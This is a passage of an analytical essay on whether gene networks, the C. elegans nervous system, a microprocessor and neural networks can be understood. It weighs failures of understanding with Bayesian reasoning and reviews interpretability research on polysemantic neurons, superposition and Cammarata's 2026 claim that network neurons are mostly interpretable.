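For most of these motifs, Adler and Medzhitov used a stricter comparison than the one behind the figure of 1.7. Genes in a simple random network all have a similar number of links, but real networks have a few genes with many links, which alone creates extra feed-forward loops. They compared each network with random ones in which every gene kept its own number of incoming and outgoing links, and the motifs were still over-represented.

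Genes can occupy seven positions within motifs. A gene can occupy any combination of them, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, but only 46 occurred. Cell types that shared more motif genes also had more similar activity across about 20,000 genes.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because Adler and Medzhitov inferred the links rather than observing them directly. They used software that looks for genes whose activity rises and falls together and then checks the DNA for suitable binding sites. Cells with similar gene activity would tend to share inferred motifs even if the motifs had no influence on that activity. Adler and Medzhitov acknowledge that only experiments that disturb particular genes could show whether the motifs are a cause.

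There is also evidence that a motif's function depends on its surroundings. Singh and colleagues review models in which one gene of a feed-forward loop also regulates itself. The pulse-producing type of loop still gives a pulse if its input starts high. But if the input starts low and the intermediate gene, Y, regulates itself, the output rises after a delay and stays high. Someone who identified the loop but missed the self-regulation would predict the wrong behaviour in this second case.

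Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to understand a system. Singh and colleagues describe a disagreement about the network that turns stationary tissue cells into mobile ones, a change that also occurs in cancer. Its core consists of two pairs of components, and the members of each pair suppress each other. In one model, both pairs are switches with two stable states. In the other model, one pair is a switch with three stable states and the second pair only filters out noise. The models have the same core wiring but make different assumptions about it, so they differ in how they explain cells that stop halfway through the change.

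These findings are evidence that people could not understand a cell by listing its motifs, but they are much weaker evidence of intractable opacity. Researchers discovered how a self-regulating gene changes a feed-forward loop by writing and solving equations for three genes, and the same method works for somewhat larger combinations. It is an open question whether the method still gives insight with the 220 to 275 genes in one of the intestine networks.

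### The case for dense interconnection

Mellis and Raj take the opposing view in *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), a perspective article in *Genome Research*. They doubt that biologists can understand cells, at least in animals, by explaining small circuits and then combining the explanations. That approach assumes that cells are *modular*, meaning that their parts work more or less independently, as the parts of a human-designed circuit do. They see no reason to expect evolution to produce modules.

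One of their main examples is Thompson's circuit, particularly its unconnected cells. They call the solution neither modular nor readily comprehensible, but they discuss only the original experiment. Thompson and Layzell later divided the circuit into three parts with different roles and proposed a plausible function for the unconnected cells, so it is a poor example of a system that stays opaque.

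The biological evidence is stronger. The gut of the worm *C. elegans* develops from a small number of cells, and geneticists have studied the process for decades. Early experiments suggested that the gene *elt-2* was the "master regulator" that turns a cell into a gut cell, but worms without it still formed something close to a gut. Biologists then turned to a similar gene, *elt-7*. Worms that lacked both genes had much more severe defects, but some normal-looking gut cells were scattered among the abnormal ones. By 2015, biologists still had not identified some factors that they had known for almost 20 years must exist.

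Raj and colleagues had studied the same system, using worms with a mutation that leaves some embryos without gut cells. They traced the difference between embryos to random variation in the activity of one gene, which has to pass a threshold for gut cells to form. Their model predicted that reducing the variation would lead more embryos to form gut cells, and an experiment confirmed it. In *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other*, Mellis and Raj use this apparent success as an example of failure, because nothing the team tried fully restored the precision of a normal worm.

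The worm gut also complicates the argument from robustness. A cell can tolerate the loss of a gene if another gene does much the same job, as *elt-2* and *elt-7* seem to do. This kind of robustness makes a system harder to understand, because geneticists usually find out what a part does by removing it, and removing one part at a time has little visible effect when another can do its job.

Measurements of whole cells suggest that tangled interactions among genes are common. Disturbing almost any gene changes the activity of many others, often thousands, which rarely fall into tidy groups. Researchers can turn connective-tissue cells into neurons by activating three transcription factors, but the new neurons keep traces of their old gene activity. Mellis and Raj infer that a cell's type depends on many quantities rather than a few master switches.

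Mellis and Raj also record two replies. Atay and Skotheim argued that most of the thousands of changes may make no difference to the cell, leaving a core of understandable circuits in a background of noise. Rob Phillips pointed out that many sciences looked messy until decades of careful work put them in order. His group had explained a good deal of gene regulation in *E. coli* with one principle based on the concentrations of transcription factors. Mellis and Raj were unsure whether such successes would carry over from bacteria to animals.

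Researchers could test Atay and Skotheim's reply by reversing the supposedly irrelevant changes and checking whether the cell behaves differently. Phillips's reply is harder to test, because "it will take more work" is compatible with almost any amount of failure. It does have some historical support, since Haldane's and Bohr's claims about living matter did not hold up.

Mellis and Raj think that small modules may be the wrong framework for understanding cells, but they do not claim that cells are intractably opaque. They hope that computers will find patterns in more dimensions than people can picture. These patterns would give people understanding if someone can translate them into a form that people can follow, and otherwise only prediction and control.

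### Which findings get noticed

Both sides argue from examples, and several selection effects influence which examples they have. In 2019, one reader of Wentworth's review worried that biologists detect simple links more easily than complicated ones. We can work out how large such a bias would have to be.

Links missing at random could not produce the motifs. If biologists had found only half of all links, they would see half of the self-regulating genes and an eighth of the feed-forward loops, but the numbers expected by chance would shrink by the same factors. Missing links could explain the motifs only if some links were easier to find than others. To account for the 40 self-regulating genes, biologists would have to be about 33 times as likely to notice a gene's link to itself as any other link, which seems unlikely.

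A smaller bias could explain the excess of feed-forward loops. A loop has three links, so if each were three times as easy to find as the average link, the map would show 3³ = 27 times too many loops, which is close to the actual excess of about 25 times. That could happen if biologists had studied a few famous genes very thoroughly and had missed at least two-thirds of all links. The count of feed-forward loops is therefore less reliable than it looks, although such a bias would not affect what biologists have learned about how the loops work.

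The bacterial map also contains almost no feedback loops apart from self-regulation, which *Book Review* treats as another sign of order. This evidence is more open to doubt, because biologists might overlook feedback loops. Every gene in a loop affects every other, which makes it hard to separate causes from effects. But biologists do find pairs of genes that regulate each other in the networks that control development, so they can detect at least short loops.

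Another bias favours large effects. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* points out that a scientific story is more satisfying with one or two protagonists, and that geneticists tend to choose mutations with obvious consequences. A geneticist studying human height this way would look at exceptionally tall or short people and find a few genes with large effects.

Studies that scan the whole genome avoid much of this bias, and their results differ. Around 80% of the variation in people's height is genetic. By 2010 geneticists had identified 180 variants that affect height, but these accounted for only about 12.5% of the genetic part, or 10% of all variation. Most of the rest appears to come from a very large number of variants, each with a tiny effect, so a short account of a few genes cannot explain why one person is taller than another.

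This is good evidence that textbook mechanisms are unusually simple, but it does not show that height is opaque. When many small effects simply add up, people can understand the total without following each one. Cases where the small effects interact are harder to understand.

Other sources besides Alon's textbook also use biased samples. Mellis and Raj were trying to provoke a debate and chose cases that had resisted explanation. Thompson and Layzell picked the strangest circuit they knew of, so their partial success is more impressive than it would be on a typical circuit.

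None of these collections can show what share of evolved mechanisms people are able to understand. A researcher could get a better estimate by choosing 100 *E. coli* genes at random and asking specialists how well they can explain how each one is controlled. The share with a good explanation would be a lower limit on the share people are able to explain, because researchers may not have studied some of the other genes closely.

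## How much a failure to understand should count

A forecaster can use past claims and evolved systems to set a prior probability that a system is intractably opaque, but then has to account for failed attempts to understand it. How much these failures should raise the probability depends mostly on how hard people tried and what tools they used.

### The size of the update

Let p be the prior, and let q be the chance that people would still have failed, after the same effort, if the system were understandable. Failure is certain if the system is opaque, so the likelihood ratio is 1/q. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of opacity:

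p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Counting gives the same result. If people try to explain 1,000 systems and 200 of them are opaque, so that p is 0.2, all 200 stay unexplained. With only a small effort, where q is 0.8, 640 of the 800 understandable systems also stay unexplained, and the chance that an unexplained system is opaque is 200/840, or 24%. With a very large effort, where q is 0.1, only 80 understandable systems stay unexplained, and the chance is 200/280, or 71%.

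Two people with the same prior can therefore look at the same failure and end up 47 percentage points apart. The prior also matters, since starting from 10% would give 12% and 53% in the two cases. But much of the dispute over cells and neural networks is about q. The biologist in Wentworth's anecdote thought the tangled state of biology was strong evidence, which makes sense only if biologists would probably have sorted it out by now if that were possible. Wentworth replied that biologists had not finished yet, which implies that q is still high.

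The formula is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to use a failure to meet a different standard from the one p refers to. Researchers who failed to explain all of a system, for example, may still have explained most of it. The other is to count the failure twice, which happens if p already reflects it, as a prior based on past claims of opacity may.

### What determines q

As Wentworth pointed out, how much a failure counts depends on the skill, effort and incentives of the people who tried. Many people may use a system every day without lowering q, because none of them is trying to explain it. Access to the system also matters. Thompson and Layzell, for example, could not observe some signals in their evolved circuit without stopping it from working.

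A simple model treats effort as a quantity E, measured in team-years, and assumes that each team-year has the same small chance r of success. The chance of failing every time is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself E times, which for small r is close to

q = e^(−rE)

If r is 2%, q falls to 0.8 after 11 team-years and to 0.1 after 115. The odds of opacity double with every 35 team-years of failure.

The model's main weakness is that nobody knows r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 5% per team-year, because existing methods suit the problem, or 0.1%, because they don't. After 100 team-years, q would be 0.007 in the first case and 0.905 in the second, which averages to 0.46. A 20% prior probability that the system is opaque then rises to 35%. Using the average rate of 2.55% instead would give a q of 0.08 and a probability of 76%, which is too high because long failure is often better evidence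 that the methods are wrong than that the system is opaque.

The model also counts every team-year as an independent attempt. If ten teams each have a q of 0.8 and fail for unrelated reasons, the combined q is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, but it stays near 0.8 if they all use the same unsuitable method. Some problems also have to be solved in stages, so early work has almost no chance of reaching the final answer but makes later success more likely.

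A new instrument can change the rate suddenly. Astronomers could have looked at stars through telescopes for another thousand years without learning what they were made of, but they identified elements in them within a few years of learning to read spectra. If E₁ is the effort before the new instrument and E₂ the effort after it, each with its own rate, then

q = e^(−(r₁E₁ + r₂E₂))

When r₁ is close to zero, the earlier effort barely counts, however long it lasted.

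### Testing the methods on a chip that engineers understand

One way to estimate q is to try the methods on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console.

A team called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. Their map was accurate enough to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore record and alter any part of the simulated chip, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was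 too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each one starting up.

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by seeing which abilities an animal loses when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by holding each one permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, for 186 it stopped only one, and for the rest it made no difference. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition and have no special connection with any game, but someone who had only these results might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

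Another common method is to find out what a neuron responds to. A few transistors switched on most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to certain sights. Jonas and Kording give five examples of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness.

Other methods found real structure but explained little. An analysis of the wiring in one region sorted the transistors into types that partly matched their roles, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms similar to those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's detected some true influences and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors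 to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

An engineering student could explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that adds or compares them, and stores the result. None of the methods produced anything close to this account, even with complete data.

The chip is certainly understandable, so the failure of these methods shows that their q can be high. Suppose they would explain only 5% of understandable systems as complex as this one. Then q is 0.95, and their failure on a brain would raise the probability that it is permanently opaque from 20% to just 21%. Failures at a hundred laboratories using the same methods would add little evidence, because they would probably all have the same cause.

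The test was narrow, however, because Jonas and Kording applied the methods in a standard way to three fixed behaviours. They pointed out that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. A patient team that designed its own experiments might have done much better, so q is lower for neuroscientists in general than for this set of methods.

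The result is also not evidence that brains are understandable. Engineers can explain the chip because its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders and registers, and these form a processor. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy. Jonas and Kording drew a conclusion only about methods. They thought neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the field's current methods.

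The same kind of test can make a failure count for more. If a method correctly explained eight of ten systems whose workings were already known, then failed on a similar new one, q would be about 0.2, and a 20% prior would rise to 56%.

### A worm with 302 neurons

A failure to understand the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should probably count heavily. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections. Yet Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, write that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour is still unresolved.

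Forty years is a misleading measure of the effort, because for most of that time biologists had the wiring map but lacked the tools to study the neurons' activity. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and a colour-coding method that lets them identify almost every neuron in a living worm dates from 2021. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, had to infer many electrical properties from other species. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating the brain of any animal.

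Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If biologists had a 5% chance of success each year for 40 years, q would be e⁻², or 0.14, and a 20% prior would rise to 65%. If the chance was instead 0.5% a year for the first 35 years and 5% a year for the five years since colour-coding arrived, q would be 0.65 and the prior would rise only to 28%.

A recent reversal shows how a failure to understand can come from the method. Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. In 2023 the group reported that a model based on the wiring map could not reproduce how signals travelled. Some neurons responded without a synapse connecting them to the stimulated neuron, which suggested that chemicals were carrying signals outside the wiring.

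Later work by the group seemed to widen the gap. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted 188 head neurons into 20 groups by wiring and six by signalling. The two groupings had a similarity score of about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, clearly formed a group in both.

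But the group had also built a different model, which allowed neurons to influence each other directly only where the map shows a connection. According to *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, this model's predictions matched responses in new worms 92% as well as repeated measurements of the responses matched each other. The model explained responses between unconnected neurons by signals passing through several others. Shuffling the wiring made the predictions much worse, and adding connections that are not on the map did not improve them. The new model used the 2023 stimulation data, so the earlier failure was largely due to the modelling.

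This is better evidence of prediction than of understanding. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the group, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that the source of the causal influence was still hidden inside the model. Buelow suggested testing it on a part of the nervous system that biologists already understand fairly well, which is the idea behind Jonas and Kording's test.

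Biologists have gone further with some individual behaviours. A crawling worm changes direction by backing up and then bending its head to one side. Researchers had assumed the new direction was random, but *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kramer, Wan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the turns tend to correct the worm's course towards an attractive smell or away from an unpleasant one. The team recorded 32 moving worms, identified an average of 102 neurons in each, and found that certain neurons become active in a fixed order during every turn. Some respond to the smell's location, some anticipate the direction of the turn and some drive the movement. A chemical called tyramine coordinates the sequence. Experiments that interfered with particular cells supported this account.

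Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that can still predict the worm's overall neural activity only about 20 seconds ahead, after training on recordings from 284 worms. If the current trend held, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity, although each experiment records only some of the neurons.

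Lifelike simulations are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. One, BAAIWorm, uses 136 simulated neurons to reproduce the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. But in *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Since worms have no legs, the realistic walking showed nothing about how either animal works.

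The worm is therefore not intractably opaque if the standard is answering one specific question, such as how it turns towards a smell. Biologists have not explained most of its mechanisms, and this failure should count as some evidence of opacity because the worm is tiny and closely studied, but it should count for less than the 40 years suggest. The worm is also an imperfect guide to neural networks, which are far larger but in which researchers can record every neuron at once.

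### Old problems in mathematics

It is easier to test what a problem's age proves in mathematics, because people can usually agree on when a problem has been solved. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after reading only part of its input. Around 1999, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson started working on whether an ordinary computer could give the same answer on most inputs without reading exponentially more. A conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis implies that it could. As Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, two mathematicians announced a proof in 2019 but withdrew it after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw.

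In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

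Anyone who concluded that the solution was beyond human understanding because the problem had gone unsolved for 27 years would have been wrong. The inference was weak even before AI could help. If mathematicians had a 3% chance of solving the problem each year, the probability of 27 years of failure (q) would be 0.44, and a 20% prior that the solution was beyond human understanding would have risen only to 36%. The proof also shows that a result can be hard to find without being as hard to understand, since people had failed to find it for decades but experts could follow it within weeks once it existed.

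The rate of success changed within a year. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help researchers who were stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole good paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By August 2026, Aaronson (2026) noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One result disproved Connes' rigidity conjecture, a claim from the early 1980s about algebras built from groups. A forecaster who had estimated r from the previous 40 years would have expected very few of these results.

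These successes do not show that every old problem will soon be solved. Announcements usually leave out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof line by line. No such check exists for an explanation of how a worm's brain works, so the rate at which problems like that are solved may not rise as fast.

Someone can also have a correct proof without understanding it. Feige writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to those at major theoretical computer science conferences, are becoming more common. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without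 understanding them. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining each paper.

A single success rules out intractable opacity only if people understand the result. A proof that a computer has checked but nobody can follow establishes that a theorem is true, but not whether humans could understand why. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof counts as a success because experts worked through it. If an AI system produced an explanation of a brain or a neural network that nobody could follow, a forecaster would have to treat the explanation as another unexplained object and estimate a new q from the time people had spent trying to understand it. The new q would be close to 1 at first.

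## What has been found inside neural networks

The neuroscience tests on a microprocessor showed that methods can fail on a system that people can understand. The same doubt applies to some famous evidence about neural networks. For several years, researchers found that many single neurons responded to combinations of things that made no sense together, and much of the field took this as a sign that networks store concepts tangled together. In October 2026, one of the people who first reported such a combination announced that he had misread it.

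### The neuron for cats and cars

Google built the network InceptionV1 in 2014 to recognise what is in a photograph. To find out what one of its neurons responds to, researchers can show the network many images and see which raise the neuron's output the most. They can also have a computer alter an image step by step until the output is as high as possible. Many neurons responded to one recognisable kind of thing, such as curves or dogs' heads. But in 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

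A neuron that responded to both cats and cars became the standard example of a *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons*, cats and cars had no underlying feature in common as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron had simply ended up responding to both.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. If most neurons are this hard to interpret, researchers can learn little from one neuron's high output about what the network has detected.

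### Superposition

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this would be useful. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and dogs alone would take up several of them. The essay also shows how two neurons can represent five concepts.

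Treat the outputs of the two neurons as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and give each concept an arrow of length 1 from the centre. The five arrows point in directions 72 degrees apart. When a concept is present, the point moves to the tip of its arrow. Later neurons check for each concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's arrow:

reading = cos(angle between the two arrows)

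The concept that is present has a reading of 1, its two neighbours have 0.31, and the other two have −0.81. If later neurons respond only to readings of 0.5 or more, they detect the right concept.

The scheme fails when two non-neighbouring concepts are present together. Adding their arrows gives each a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the concept between them a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Later neurons therefore miss both concepts and detect the absent one between them. In the essay's example, a dog and a heart together look like an apple. But if each concept appears independently in one input in 1,000, two of the five appear together in only about one input in 100,000, so the network gains three extra concepts while making very few mistakes.

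A large group of neurons could store far more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction in the space of their activations. With 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, so a network could store far more than 1,000 concepts with little confusion between them.

Superposition, in which concepts that rarely occur together can share neurons, made networks look arbitrary. A neuron could combine cats with bagpipes just as reasonably as cats with cars, so knowing which concepts it combines would reveal almost nothing about how the network works.

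Researchers might be able to recover the arrows even if the hypothesis is true, so it does not imply that a network is intractably opaque. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways in which polysemantic neurons can arise, so finding them does not prove the hypothesis. In the simplest, two neurons store two concepts whose arrows are at right angles to each other but point diagonally. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although there are as many neurons as concepts.

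### Looking for better units than neurons

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's output on each word of other passages. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 5,200 neurons (about 1.7%) had a description that accounted for about half of the variation in their output.

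The same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

These results seemed to support superposition, but they have the same weakness as the microprocessor results. A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple description, or that it had one that the method failed to find.

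Many researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that learn to copy the outputs of one part of the network being studied. A sparse autoencoder has many more units than the part it copies, but its training keeps nearly all of them at zero at any moment. Each unit, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one of superposition's arrows. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside its model Claude. When the researchers boosted this feature, Claude brought the bridge into its answers even where it was irrelevant, as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes.

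*Circuit tracing*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, follows how such features influence one another. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The trace showed that the model was already representing possible rhymes at the break between the lines. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

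The experiment with Dallas and Texas also used circuit tracing. This method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts, so it is mainly relevant to the least demanding of the three claims about a language model, that researchers could answer one named question. Explaining most of a model's mechanisms would require a far higher success rate.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after finding that linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability methods, calls one simple way to build a linear probe "the dumbest possible technique." A researcher averages a network's activity over many inputs that involve a concept, then uses the result to recognise the concept elsewhere.

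That comparison tested only whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, where a probe has the advantage of being built for the specific concept. It is weak evidence about whether networks have an understandable structure, but it did show that features that looked meaningful were not necessarily the best way to answer a specific question. Olah had already warned that a large part of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

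Plausible features can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of locations without allowing for chance results. The paper points out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

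A network with random weights has not learned anything, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. If a method produces equally convincing explanations for trained and random networks, a convincing explanation is no evidence that a network has learned anything (its likelihood ratio is 1). Researchers can check for this by also applying each method to a random network and comparing the results.

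OpenAI tried changing the network instead. In November 2025 it described small language models it had trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. One model had learned to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced the whole mechanism. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks. Another outputs a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones, and a later component copies that value to the place where the text ends.

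For simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is good evidence that training can produce mechanisms people can follow completely. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones of the same ability, so the result is little evidence of whether people can understand a large model that already exists.

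### Cammarata's second look

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had moved to the startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable, so researchers do not need to untangle them with a second network first. He also argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition, including those he had helped to publish.

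He had seen the images that activate the cat and car neuron hundreds of times. When he spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common, he noticed a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its output.

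These further cases matter more than the original pair because the description correctly predicts the neuron's response to a pool table, which it could have got wrong, whereas it is easy to find something that two pictures have in common. The V shape is a less obvious explanation for the cat legs in earlier images of what the neuron responds to. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

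The other famous example came from the same 2020 work. A car detector in InceptionV1 appeared to pass its signal to a group of neurons that otherwise detected dogs, and the researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the group for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition but does not show that superposition never occurs.

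Cammarata's experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. He retrained the network with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to 100% of those in the new one were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that would be expected if networks combine them when they run out of neurons. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has a neuron for each.

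Cammarata says he now mostly understands the retrained network, which would make it a network whose mechanisms have mostly been explained. However, he judged the neurons himself, and he did not report how much of the network's accuracy his explanations would recover. InceptionV1 is also tiny compared with a modern language model.

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things, but anyone with copies of the network saved during training can follow each step.

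Other neurons seem polysemantic only because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. In a leading language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some text in Bengali. The characters turned out to encode words containing "pr", and when he translated the Bengali, he found the same connection.

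### What counts as one job

Cammarata then used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. In his essay, he also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its *neuron poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

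A neuron in such a model can have a positive or a negative output, and each sign counts as one pole. The second neuron in OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, for example, has one pole for double marks and another for single marks. Counting poles separately makes sense because the two signs have opposite effects on later parts of the network, but it also raises the score, because a neuron with unrelated functions at its two poles counts as two clean poles. If each pole has a 90% chance of being clean, independently of the other, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

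Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also depend on several judgements. One is how weak a response to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak responses adds meanings. Another is how broadly to define a job, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. The tools also sometimes assigned the *Titanic* neuron an unrelated job when it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", because they used only the words that came before. Cammarata thought a single score was not very important but included one because early readers wanted a number.

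Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the standard for a single meaning was too loose and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, gives an invented example that shows why the looseness matters. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone realises that Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to show how an observer can overlook a real pattern, but a clever person, or a language model with plenty of time, could probably find some connection between almost any six things. Judges who know they are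 looking for one job may find one whether or not it exists. A good control would be to give them random mixtures of examples from different neurons and count how often they still reported a single job.

The apparent rise from 1.7% to 90% impressed many readers most. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *I Can See Everything*, pointed out that these figures do not measure the same thing. They come from different models, and the 2023 project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's output, whereas the audit tested whether a pole had one main job. A neuron can have one main job that nobody has described well enough to predict its output.

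The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, but they come from different tests. Chance alone would shift a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way, so sample size does not explain the gap. Better tools probably account for some of the increase and a more lenient question for the rest, but it is impossible to tell from these two figures how much each contributed.

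Mowshowitz nevertheless considered the essay an important update about how language models work. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon predicted that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history, and that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, would have to lower his estimate of the danger. IBTimes UK reported that Yudkowsky answered with a parable instead of accepting the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky had lowered his estimate slightly.

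Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a commercial interest in the result. Its business is interpretability, so its prospects are better if networks are understandable. That is a reason to give its unaided judgements less weight, but Qwen3-32B is public, so anyone can examine the same neurons. By late November, at least one outside group was preparing to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons itself.

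### Do the descriptions predict anything?

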